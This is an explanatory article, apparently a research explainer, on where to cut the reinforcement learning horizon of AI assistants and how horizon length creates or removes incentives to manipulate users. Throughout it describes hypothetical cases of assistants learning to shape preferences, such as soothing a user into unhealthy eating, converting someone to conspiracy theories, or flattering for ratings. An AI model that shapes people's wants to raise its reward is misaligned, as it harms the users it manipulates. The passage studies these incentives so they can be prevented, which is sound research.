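# Where to cut the reinforcement learning horizon of AI assistants: at the end of the task, the session, or later

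## What is a training horizon, and where can it be cut?

AI assistants such as chatbots and coding agents get much of their behaviour from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that were rewarded highly. A reply can affect a user for years, so the reward cannot cover everything that follows, and developers have to stop counting consequences at some point. The training horizon is how far past an action a consequence can occur and still change the reward credited to that action.

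A long horizon lets training reward an assistant for asking a question now and giving a better answer later. It also lets training reward the assistant for changing the user so that the user becomes easier to please, which makes it hard to choose where to cut the horizon. One proposal is to cut it at the end of the task or the session, on the grounds that questions and plans mostly increase reward before then, while changes to the user mostly increase it afterwards.

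### Reinforcement learning for an assistant

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For an assistant, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is a reply, and the policy is the language model itself. A reward is a number that scores a step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the loop of action and reward with a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat switches the heater at random at first, but over many trials its policy settles on heating the room when it is cold.

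Turning on the heater in a very cold room earns nothing at that moment, since the reward comes some steps later, once the room has warmed. So training scores an action by its return, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{t+H-1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps whose rewards enter the sum. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its original value. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end, after which a new run begins. In preference training for language models, developers usually set $\gamma$ to 1, as Lambert notes, so the horizon alone determines which rewards count, and each of those counts in full.

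With $H = 1$, only the immediate reward counts. Suppose a user asks for "a short speech for Saturday" without naming the occasion, and the assistant can either guess the occasion or ask. If it guesses, users would rate the first speech 0.6 and the corrected version 0.3. If it asks, they would rate the question 0.2 and the speech that follows 1. Guessing therefore earns more reward with $H = 1$ (0.6 against 0.2), but asking earns more with $H = 2$ and no discounting (1.2 against 0.9).

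$H$ can mean either the length of an episode or the depth of planning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two, and treats the depth of planning as a window of fixed length that moves forward with each action. For example, one action might pay a steady reward for as long as the policy repeats it, while another pays a larger reward once and nothing afterwards. In an episode of fixed length, the best policy takes the steady reward until the last step and then takes the larger one. With a moving window of more than one step, it never takes the larger reward, because collecting the steady reward now and the larger one later always looks better. A cut at the end of a task or session works like the end of an episode, so almost no later reward counts toward an assistant's last reply before the cut.

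### From single replies to whole conversations

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply, including any tool use in between. Early preference training ended the horizon after one turn. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the training environment presents a customer's prompt, the model writes a response, a reward model (a second network that predicts which responses human raters prefer) scores it, and the episode ends. Researchers call this set-up a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where one pull has no effect on the next.

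Including conversations in the training data did not lengthen the horizon. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes the common workaround for multi-turn dialogue, which was to treat everything before the last reply as fixed context and train only on that reply. A model trained this way is trained to finish conversations it did not conduct and is not rewarded for steering its own conversations to a good end.

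Single turns are also hard for people to rate. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that a rater can hardly tell whether a clarifying question is better than a direct answer without seeing how the user reacts and what the assistant does next. Its method compares two complete conversations. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) still describes next-turn rewards as typical, and trains on simulated continuations of the conversation instead.

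Training over longer horizons has since spread. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey since extended to papers from April 2026, describes a substantial shift of research towards multi-turn interaction and writes the objective as a sum over the whole conversation. It counts a task as interactive only if the model's reply affects what the user says next, which rules out replaying old transcripts. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) takes its reward from outcomes that emerge during the conversation, such as a completed task, a resolved issue or a purchase. However, Lambert still lists the single turn as the usual case in preference training, with multi-turn work as the longer-horizon variant.

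### Four places to stop

A task starts with a user's request and ends when the user accepts an outcome or abandons the task. It may take one turn or many weeks. A session is one continuous stretch of interaction. It ends when the user leaves or the product clears the assistant's working context, which is the text the model can use for its next reply.

Take someone who is organising a house move and one evening asks an assistant to compare removal firms. Developers could stop counting the consequences of the answer at any of four points:

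- After the turn. The answer earns whatever the user, or a reward model standing in for the user, makes of it on the spot.
- After the task. Credit runs until the move is over, or until the user gives up on the assistant and phones a cousin with a van.
- After the session. Credit runs to the end of the evening, whatever the state of the move.
- After the whole relationship. Everything counts until the user abandons the product, including next year's requests and whatever the assistant has done to the user's tastes in the meantime.

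A training horizon that ends with the task is a task-boundary limit, and one that ends with the session is a session-boundary limit. Either limit can be the shorter one. The proposal to stop "at the end of the task or session" doesn't distinguish between them, which sometimes does no harm. For example, if a cook asks for a recipe in metric units, gets it and leaves, the task and the session end at the same point.

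One session can contain several tasks. An office worker might ask the assistant to draft a complaint to a landlord, then explain a payslip, then suggest a film. Cutting the horizon at the end of the session is a looser limit than cutting it at the end of each task, because a generous rating for the film suggestion could reinforce flattery the assistant used while drafting the complaint.

When a doctoral student works on a thesis chapter from March to June, one task spans dozens of sessions, so here the task is longer than the session rather than shorter. A horizon that ends with the task then lasts three months, which is long enough for an assistant to change the student's opinions and be rewarded for the results. Ending the horizon with each session prevents this, but it also gives no credit for an outline written in March that proves useful in May. Much of the dispute over where to cut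 the horizon is about cases like this one.

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night about nothing in particular has a relationship with it but no task, so the horizon can't be cut at the end of a task.

Where a session ends depends on how the product is designed. *Homebot* (2026) describes a home assistant that keeps a chat's history until the user types a command to clear it, so a chat session could in principle last for months. The same assistant's voice sessions start with a wake word and end on completion or after a timeout. *Richard* (2026) describes a voice assistant whose background tasks continue after the voice session ends.

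Researchers who study usage logs have to infer where a session ends from gaps in activity. In *The New Shape of Search* (2026), a study of how people use conversational AI alongside search, raising the gap that ends a session from 15 to 60 minutes cut the share of sessions classed as "contained" from 46.9% to 29.2%, though nobody's behaviour had changed. The study also cautions that providers' sessions are not validated labels for tasks. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) notes that search researchers tend to treat a session as all the interactions that serve one information need. This definition makes task and session the same thing, which hides the cases where they differ.

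### What "cutting the horizon" can mean

"Cutting the horizon" can refer to any of three changes, and a developer can make any one of them without the others.

The simplest way to cut the horizon is to leave every reward after the boundary out of the return. If the boundary falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, nothing that happens on Wednesday can change the credit for a reply on Tuesday. The user may still come back on Wednesday with opinions that Tuesday's reply altered, and the assistant may earn better ratings as a result, but those ratings don't count toward the credit for Tuesday's reply.

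Another change is to reset the state, which means that the training program replaces the user, real or simulated, with a new one. The algorithm need not treat a reset as the end of the rewards. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a standard software library for training environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination means that no further reward exists, so the algorithm sets the value of everything after the final state to zero. Truncation means that the run stopped because time ran out, so the algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

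One example is a car race over a set number of laps. With termination, nothing past the finishing line counts, so a car can cross it on course for a crash. With truncation, training still counts the reward expected after the line, so the policy gives up some speed to stay safe for laps it will never drive. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a change to a common training algorithm that keeps this estimate of later reward whenever the environment resets without a true ending. A developer who resets the user after every session but trains this way has therefore not limited the horizon to the session.

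The remaining change is to what the reward measures. A user's rating at the end of a session can only reflect what has happened by then, but a flag for whether the user came back within a week depends on what happens during that week, even if the training code attaches it to a single reply and then ends the episode. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube's 2016 recommender. It chose videos one at a time, so its horizon was nominally one step, but it chose them by predicted watch time for the whole session. They prove that if developers keep retraining such a predictor on the system's own results, and its estimates are accurate enough, the system's choices converge on those of a learner that optimizes the long-term measure directly.

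The training horizon therefore depends on both which rewards the return counts and what those rewards measure. Limiting it to the session requires a return that stops when the session ends and a reward that contains no information from after the session, and a reset alone guarantees neither.

### Preference shaping

Cutting the horizon is meant to prevent preference shaping, which is changing what a user wants, believes or approves of in a way that raises the assistant's reward. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing a user's worries about health earns better ratings than continually encouraging good habits. It soothes Alice's worries, and in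 time she stops worrying, orders fast food with the assistant's help, and is sincerely satisfied.

No lie need have passed between them, and the assistant needs no intention to manipulate. It is enough that soothing scored well.

An assistant can also raise its ratings by learning what Alice wants, without changing what she wants. Suppose it notices that she leaves the kale and finishes the lentils, and begins to suggest lentils. Its picture of Alice has changed, but her wish to eat well has not. In the first story, Alice's preferences shifted towards something easier to supply, and the assistant's picture of her may be no more accurate than before. We cannot distinguish the two cases by ratings alone, since the user ends up content in both. Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's preferences change with how they would have changed had the system done nothing. This comparison would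 detect the soothing, but it would also detect a tutor getting a pupil interested in chemistry, so it reveals influence without showing that the influence is bad.

The stories also differ in when the ratings arrive. A better-chosen dinner can earn its rating the same evening. The soothing may earn little at first, then lead to good ratings over the following weeks as the user orders without guilt.

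## Why would a cut at the end of the task remove the reason to shape preferences?

The case for cutting the horizon at the end of a task rests on how long different behaviours take to pay off. An action's payback time is the number of turns or sessions after which its gains in reward exceed its cost. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Training strengthens a behaviour only if the behaviour raises the reward inside the training horizon.
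2. Good collaboration, such as asking a question or making a plan, has a short payback time. It repays its cost before the task ends.
3. Preference shaping has a long payback time. It costs reward at first and repays the cost only over later sessions.
4. So if developers set the horizon between the two payback times, training rewards the collaboration and does not reward the shaping.

The third premise is plausible because users rate each reply by the preferences they have at the time. If an assistant steers a user away from what they came for, they still want it and rate the reply lower. Steering leads to better ratings only later, when the user's preferences have changed and they return with new requests.

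This conclusion covers only what training rewards. A cut adds no penalty for changing a user's mind, and that may be an advantage. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish removing an incentive to change people's preferences from adding an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, since people also change their preferences for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument. With a cut at the end of the task, a tutor isn't penalized when a pupil comes to love chemistry, but it also gets no reward for the pupil's enthusiasm next term.

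### A worked example

Suppose a clarifying question costs 1 point, because it irritates the user a little, and adds 4 points to the reward later in the same task. Shaping costs 3 points in the first session and adds 1 point in every later session. Suppose also that the task fits inside the first session, and that each cost falls on the turn in which the assistant acts. The net credit for each action then depends on the horizon:

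| Training horizon | Clarifying question | Shaping |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | −1 | −3 |
| One task | +3 | −3 |
| Four sessions | +3 | 0 |
| Five sessions | +3 | +1 |
| Unlimited, with a discount factor of 0.9 per session | +3 | +6 |

One-turn training discourages both asking the question and shaping preferences. One-task training rewards asking but still discourages shaping, as expected from the argument. Over $n$ sessions, the total reward for shaping is $-3 + (n-1)$, which is zero at four sessions and positive from the fifth.

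With an unlimited horizon and a discount factor of $\gamma$ per session, the later gains add up to

$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

This exceeds the loss of 3 only if $\gamma$ is above 0.75. The same threshold applies without discounting if users sometimes leave for good. A user who returns after each session with probability $p$ comes back $p/(1-p)$ times on average, so shaping is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 0.75.

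The numbers are invented, so it matters which of them the conclusion depends on. If shaping loses $c$ of reward in the first session and adds $g in each later one, it breaks even at $1 + c/g$ sessions. Lowering the loss from 3 to 0.5 makes shaping worthwhile from the second session rather than the fifth, but a cut at the end of the first session still removes the reason to do it. The cut fails if shaping recovers the loss before the user leaves. For example, if shaping loses 3 and gains 3.5 the same evening, a cut at the end of the session or the task won't discourage it.

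That possibility becomes more likely as assistants become more persuasive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system's incentive to influence people depends on its power to do so, and that a system that can do so easily will often have that incentive.

The example also assumed a short task. A cut at the end of the task rules out this kind of shaping only if the task lasts four sessions or fewer, and the doctoral student's chapter takes longer than that.

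### Letting the reward change with the user

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues put the problem in mathematical form. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. A single reward function is a bad fit for Alice, who in January would rate a delivered burger as a failure and by June is delighted with it. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process gives her more than one:

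$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions. $\Theta$ is a set of cognitive states, where $\theta$ includes everything about a person that affects their ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the rater as well as the world. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the rating that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give to a step, even if they are in a different cognitive state when the step happens. For example, it can represent how Alice, as she is in January, would rate a burger in June.

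Someone then has to decide whose ratings count. If the person rates each step as they are at that step, training maximizes what the paper calls real-time reward:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning roughly use real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. A chatbot would too if developers trained it on the sum of the thumbs-up a user gives after each reply. The worked example above also assumed real-time reward. The shaping lowered the reward by 3 points while the user had the old preferences, and the rewards the user gave with the new preferences made up that loss.

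A single rating at the end of a conversation works differently, because the user gives it after the conversation may have changed them. Carroll and colleagues call this final reward, and show that it can make influence optimal even at a horizon of one step. The changed user rates every step, including the one that changed them, so their old preferences don't count in the rating. Carroll and colleagues regard ordinary preference training of language models as similar, since raters judge a reply after reading it. This is a weak point for the third premise, because shaping lowers reward at first only if the developers collect a rating from the user before the shaping has worked.

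### What counts as an influence incentive

Influence here means making a person's preferences differ from what they would have become without the system, since preferences also change on their own. *HorizonBench* (2026), a project on tracking what users want over months of conversation, includes a record of how 160 people's preferences changed around planned life events over 13 weeks. If the baseline were fixed preferences, an assistant that did nothing in those weeks would be blamed for every change.

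Carroll and colleagues write the do-nothing baseline as an inaction policy, $\pi_{noop}$. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of cognitive states that a person goes through. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes the probabilities of these sequences:

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{noop})$$

Under this definition, an influence incentive exists if every optimal policy moves the person off their natural course. If even one optimal policy leaves them on it, there is no incentive.

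The 2024 definition of an influence incentive covers side effects as well as good influence. Earlier work used a narrower notion, the instrumental control incentive, which exists only if changing the person is a means to more reward. If a system earns its reward in a way that happens to unsettle the user, but unsettling the user adds no reward, the system has an influence incentive but not an instrumental control incentive.

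It is also hard to say what inaction would be for an assistant once a user has opened it and typed a question. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the inaction policy is difficult to define in practice and use it as a theoretical tool.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his usual self. As he is now, Bob rates exposure at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would rate it at +100.

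If we count inaction as 0, a policy of constant exposure earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$ over a horizon of $H$ steps. That is −100 at horizon 1, 0 at horizon 2 (a tie with inaction), and +100 at horizon 3. From horizon 3 on, the optimal policy always turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he strongly preferred at the start that it didn't.

Whether a cut at the end of the session protects Bob depends on how long a step is. If changing him takes a whole session, the cut amounts to a horizon of 1, and training discourages the exposure. If changing him takes one turn, the exposure increases total reward by the third turn, and the cut doesn't protect him. The model doesn't specify the length of a step, because how fast people change and how soon their ratings follow are empirical questions.

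Two possible objections to this example don't affect the point about horizons, since a training algorithm adds up whatever ratings it gets. The first is that Bob's −100 is too mild. If he hates the prospect so much, his rating should be low enough to outweigh all the later gains. Carroll and colleagues reply that the other Bob could then raise his ratings in turn, and this would go on forever. The second is that if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off converted. This assumes that we can measure the two Bobs' ratings on one scale and add them up, which philosophers and economists dispute.

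The paper also gives a benign version of this example. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is up and energized, she is glad of the nudges. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so a horizon short enough to remove the incentive to convert Bob also removes the incentive to get Diana off the couch. This is a drawback of the cut for anyone who wants an assistant to help people change in ways they later welcome.

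### When a long horizon guarantees the incentive

Bob's case is a single example. Theorem 1 in the same paper covers a whole class of cases, under these assumptions:

- The model is finite, and the person has exactly two possible reward functions, an original one ($\theta_{old}$) and a changed one ($\theta_{new}$).
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The person changes only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular state, which it is able to reach.
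- Once changed, the person never changes back.

Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the long-run average of real-time reward per step when policy $\pi$ starts from situation $s$ with a person in cognitive state $\theta$. Let $s_0$ be the starting situation, $s'$ the situation just after the influence action, and $\Pi_{old}$ the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some $\epsilon > 0$,

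$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{new}) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{old}} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_{old}) > \epsilon$$

With real-time reward, changing a person is optimal at every sufficiently long horizon if the changed person will give higher ratings on average than the original person ever would.

In the proof, the system takes a fixed number of steps to reach the right state and influence the person, and it loses at most a fixed amount of reward along the way. Afterwards, its average reward per step is more than $\epsilon$ higher than under any policy that leaves the person alone, so its accumulated gain eventually exceeds the loss. In the worked example, shaping gains 1 per session, which eventually outweighs the one-off loss of 3.

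The assumptions are strong, since real people relapse and their reactions are uncertain. But the assumptions are sufficient, not necessary. Bob's case breaks the last one because he reverts as soon as the system stops, yet influencing him still increases the system's reward.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem shows only that a long horizon creates an incentive to influence a person when the changed person rates more generously. To defend the cut, we need to show that a short horizon creates no such incentive. The theorem does not imply this, and in general it is false.

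### What changes as the horizon gets longer

Carroll and colleagues identify three separate effects of a longer horizon, and two of them favour the cut.

**A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible.** If a type of influence takes ten steps, a system trained over five steps can't carry it out during training, so it can't be rewarded for it. Their 2023 paper gives the example of a recommender, which can't make a user addicted in a single step but might over many. Any influence possible at a short horizon remains possible at a longer one.

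**A longer horizon leaves more time for influence to produce a net gain.** While a system works on changing a user, it gives up reward it could have earned by simply helping, and the gains come later. Bob's case and the worked example both show this effect. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) similarly distinguishes an agent's ability to influence the user from its motive to do so, and describes the agent as needing both. A shorter horizon can remove either the ability or the motive.

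A short horizon can cause harm when it leaves out the later effects of influence, which a longer horizon would count. In the 2024 paper's example, a recommender can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward immediately, but it leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers the ratings they give afterwards.

Suppose, for illustration, that news earns a reward of 1 per step and clickbait earns 1.5, but clickbait disillusions the user, so whatever comes next earns only 0.2. At horizon 1, clickbait earns more. At horizon 2, opening with clickbait earns 1.7 and opening with news earns at least 2, so the longer horizon removes the incentive to open with clickbait. Something like this was among YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

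In an episode with a fixed end, clickbait still earns the most reward at the last step, because the user's disillusionment comes after the horizon ends. Cutting the horizon at the end of each session creates such a last step in every session.

For assistants, the equivalent of clickbait is agreeing with the user. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimized for users' well-being, argues that preference labels from single sessions favour agreement and validation over outcomes that take longer to appear. Suppose a user is growing resentful of a sister, and the assistant agrees with every complaint. The user rates the session highly that night, but the encouragement contributes to a family quarrel a month later. If the horizon ends with the session, the training signal includes the rating but not the quarrel.

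The effects can also combine, so that influence earns more reward than doing nothing only at medium horizons. In one case that Carroll and colleagues construct, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence loses 10 at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step and eventually going below zero. After five steps, influence has earned a total of 4, against 5 for doing nothing. It leads by 10 to 6 after six steps and by 19 to 15 after fifteen, but after sixteen it is behind again, 15 to 16. A developer who noticed this influence at a horizon of ten steps could remove it by shortening the horizon to five or lengthening it to sixteen.

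Real systems can influence people in many ways at once, and each way increases the system's reward over its own range of horizons. The paper describes a hypothetical recommender whose developers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait, but the longer horizon lets it learn to make users addicted. Shortening the horizon to remove the addiction would bring the clickbait back.

### Why earlier papers disagreed

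Before 2024, researchers gave conflicting advice about how long horizons should be. Krueger and colleagues argued for short ones. They studied systems that change the distribution of their own inputs, such as a news recommender that changes which users it has or what those users like. They reasoned that a system that optimizes only the present step has no incentive to cause such a shift, because the shift can improve only its future performance. But their experiments showed that building such a short-sighted system is harder than it sounds. Carroll and Chan also warned in 2023 that long horizons give more opportunities for manipulation.

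A cut at the end of the task does not always remove the reason to shape preferences. *Agent Incentives* (2021) analyses a system that makes only one decision, which posts to show a user, and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so changing the opinions is a means to more reward.

I would not treat this as a clear case of influence at a one-step horizon, however.

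*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier version of the example, in which the system maximizes clicks over a window of time. The system acts once, but its reward depends on what the user does later, so its training horizon is longer than one step. If the reward stopped before the changed opinions could affect any clicks, the incentive to change them would disappear. But a cut would not remove the incentive if opinions shifted fast enough to produce extra clicks inside the window the developers chose.

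A system with no incentive to shape preferences can still change them, so removing the incentive makes it safe only if its remaining behaviour is harmless. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a simulated recommender whose users, by assumption, grow more interested in any topic they see. When the researchers changed the objective so that the system gained no reward by changing users' preferences, those preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, but they still drifted. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations caused more, because an accurate system repeatedly shows people the same topics.

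In contrast to Krueger and colleagues, Minmin Chen suggested in a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender that a longer horizon can remove some incentives to influence users, including the incentive to show clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by arguing that they concern different kinds of influence. The advocates of short horizons considered influence that takes time to carry out or to produce a benefit, while Chen considered influence whose drawbacks appear late. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every influence incentive, and that the right trade-off depends on the domain.

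Part of the disagreement also comes from definitions. Clickbait counts as influence in the 2024 paper because the user ends up disillusioned, but the disillusionment earns the system nothing and is only a by-product of a reward it collects immediately. Krueger and colleagues could accept this example and still maintain that a one-step learner has no incentive to cause the disillusionment. Preference shaping, meaning changing a user in a way that raises the reward, is narrower than influence in general. The clickbait example therefore refutes the claim that a short horizon prevents all influence, but leaves open whether a well-placed cut removes the incentive to shape preferences.

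### What has to be true for the cut to work

The argument from payback times is valid as far as it goes, so its value depends on whether its premises hold for real assistants and real users. It needs the following claims to be true, and evidence could count against each of them:

- Most of the reward that questions and plans bring in arrives before the task ends. If a good plan mostly pays off in later tasks, the cut discourages planning along with shaping.
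- Within a task, shaping costs more reward than it earns. Flattery or persuasion that raises the same evening's ratings would be evidence against this, and so would ratings collected only after the user has changed their mind.
- Tasks end before shaping pays off. For work that runs over many sessions, a task-boundary limit may fail where a session-boundary limit would succeed.
- No reward from after the cut affects training by some other route, such as a metric that predicts whether users will return, or a choice between model versions based on how many did.
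- The behaviour that earns reward inside the task does little lasting harm as a side effect. A cut can't discourage harm that appears only after it, so if such harm is common, developers need some other way to detect it.

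## How much of the benefit of clarifying and planning arrives inside one task?

The argument for the cut assumes that a clarifying question or a plan helps enough before the task ends to justify the extra effort. Researchers have tested this mainly by training language models with rewards that cover different numbers of future turns. In most of these experiments, counting a few future turns captures much of the benefit. However, nearly all of them stop at the end of one short conversation, so they can show that questions are worth asking within a task but not how much more they help later.

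When the reinforcement learning horizon ends with the task, a clarifying question still earns reward if it helps a little within that task, even if most of its benefit comes later.

### Why a one-turn reward discourages questions

CollabLLM, a training method from Wu and colleagues, uses simulated continuations of a conversation. In one of their coding examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library for processing language, but leaves several details open. In one reply, the assistant immediately writes a program that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user never asked for. In the other, it first asks about the open details.

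Wu and colleagues scored both replies with several rewards. A language model judging only helpfulness rated the program higher because it looked more complete. Running the code gave both replies zero, since the program was wrong and the question contained no program. Adding terms for efficiency and engagement put the question slightly ahead. The question scored far higher once the reward included the next two or three turns, in which the user answered and the assistant wrote a program that passed every test.

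One-turn training also makes models worse at using what a user says next. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with a single attempt at each. They then tested it with five attempts per problem, telling it only to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where it failed all five times, it gave the same wrong answer each time.

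### How CollabLLM rewards a reply for what follows

CollabLLM assumes that the user has a goal $g$ that the assistant can't see, such as a particular article they want to end up with. Let $c$ be the conversation up to and including the assistant's latest reply, and let $f$ be one way it might continue. The multiturn-aware reward for that reply is

$$\text{MR}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[ R^*(c + f) \right]$$

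Here $R^*$ is a score for the whole conversation, including how well it achieves $g$, and $\mathbb{E}_f$ is the average over possible continuations, weighted by probability. The reward for a reply is therefore the average score of the conversations that could follow from it.

Training estimates this average by simulation:

1. The assistant writes a candidate reply.
2. A user simulator, which is a language model playing the user, responds. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave it the goal. They told it to be vague at first, to make occasional mistakes and to end the chat when satisfied.
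3. The simulator and the assistant continue for at most $w$ further turns. The number $w$ is called the window.
4. The program repeats this three times for each candidate, scores the resulting conversations and averages the scores.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

The score has two parts, $R^* \simeq R_{\text{ext}} + R_{\text{int}}$. The extrinsic part measures success at the task:

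$$R_{\text{ext}}(t, g) = S(\text{Extract}(t), y_g)$$

The program extracts the final solution from the conversation $t$ and uses a measure $S$ to compare it with a reference solution $y_g$, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. Under this part, a question earns credit only by improving the solution. The intrinsic part measures the user's experience:

$$R_{\text{int}}(t) = -\min[\lambda \cdot \text{TokenCount}(t), 1] + R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

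The first term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, which is at most 1. The second term is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives for qualities such as engagement. A question adds tokens, so it increases the sum only if the better solution or better experience outweighs the penalty for the extra reading and typing.

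CollabLLM's training horizon is shorter than a task because the window moves forward with each reply. With $w = 2$, nothing that happens more than two turns after a question can change its credit, while the training conversations averaged about five turns.

### What the training gained

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and tested it on three kinds of task with simulated users. They compared the trained model with the original and with a version they had only instructed to ask clarifying questions.

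| Task and measure | Original model | Instructed to ask | Trained with CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: similarity to the target article (BLEU, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: programs that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct final answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is the average relative improvement over the instructed model. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. They also depend on the learning algorithm. A variant trained with a different algorithm reached 38.5 on writing and 14.0% on coding, but only 13.0% on mathematics.

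Conversations also became shorter. In mathematics, the average fell from 3,400 tokens with the original model to 2,370 with the trained one, so the questions saved more text than they added. On average, a language model scored the trained model 46.3% higher on interactivity than the instructed model. This is weaker evidence than the task scores, because the training reward included a similar judgment.

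The tendency to ask carried over to new material. Wu and colleagues took a model trained only on coding and gave it questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also answered fewer of the clear questions directly, 72% compared with 90%.

### How many turns ahead are enough?

In the comparisons above, the trained model differs from the others in more than the horizon of its reward. In a further experiment on the writing task, Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the horizon by keeping the extrinsic and intrinsic terms and changing only the window, $w$. With $w = 0$, the program scores the conversation as soon as the assistant has replied. Windows of 1, 2 and 3 turns all gave better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity than $w = 0$ did.

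Longer windows generally did better, and Wu and colleagues chose $w = 2$ to balance the gains against the computation needed to simulate more turns. This suggests that much of the benefit of a question comes soon after the user answers it, although the choice partly reflects the need to limit computation.

*Ask or Answer* (2026) made a similar comparison for an assistant that responds to people who believe health misinformation and must decide when to ask more questions and when to correct them. Replacing the assistant's forward-looking reward with one based only on the user's next response lowered its overall score from 0.71 to 0.60. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues found that training with up to five attempts at a problem worked better than training with one, but allowing ten brought no significant further gain.

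Some questions take longer to show a benefit. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an assistant to question the user before it starts a long research report. Raising the limit on clarifying turns from 3 to 9 improved both the assistant's coverage of what the user wanted and the report. Raising it further to 12 added very little coverage and made the report worse. A two-turn window would end before the report existed, so the first question could get no credit for improving it. A horizon that runs to the end of the task avoids this problem because it lengthens with the task.

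A developer can also combine the two distances. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards each question for the information it immediately brings out plus the average result of simulated conversations that continue from the user's answer.

### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant. They rated the interaction every three turns and the document at the end, both on a scale from 1 to 10.

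The paper reports a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, which matches the gap between the shares of participants who rated their document "very good" after working with CollabLLM (56.9%) and with the original model (39.3%). The average difference was much smaller. In a later summary for Microsoft Research, Wu and colleagues put the gain in document quality over the best alternative at 0.12 points out of 10.

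People using CollabLLM finished 10.4% faster than those using the original model and 15.6% faster than those using the model instructed to ask questions. People were slowest with the instructed model because it often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it kept repeating them. An assistant therefore has to learn when a question is worth asking, and a standing instruction to ask doesn't teach it that.

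Ratings given during the conversations suggest that people noticed the benefit within a single sitting. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while those of the other two assistants rose as the conversation went on. Conversations averaged 28 minutes, including breaks. Each person wrote only one document, so the study did not test whether the same questions would have helped them a week later.

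### A simulated user who can't change their mind

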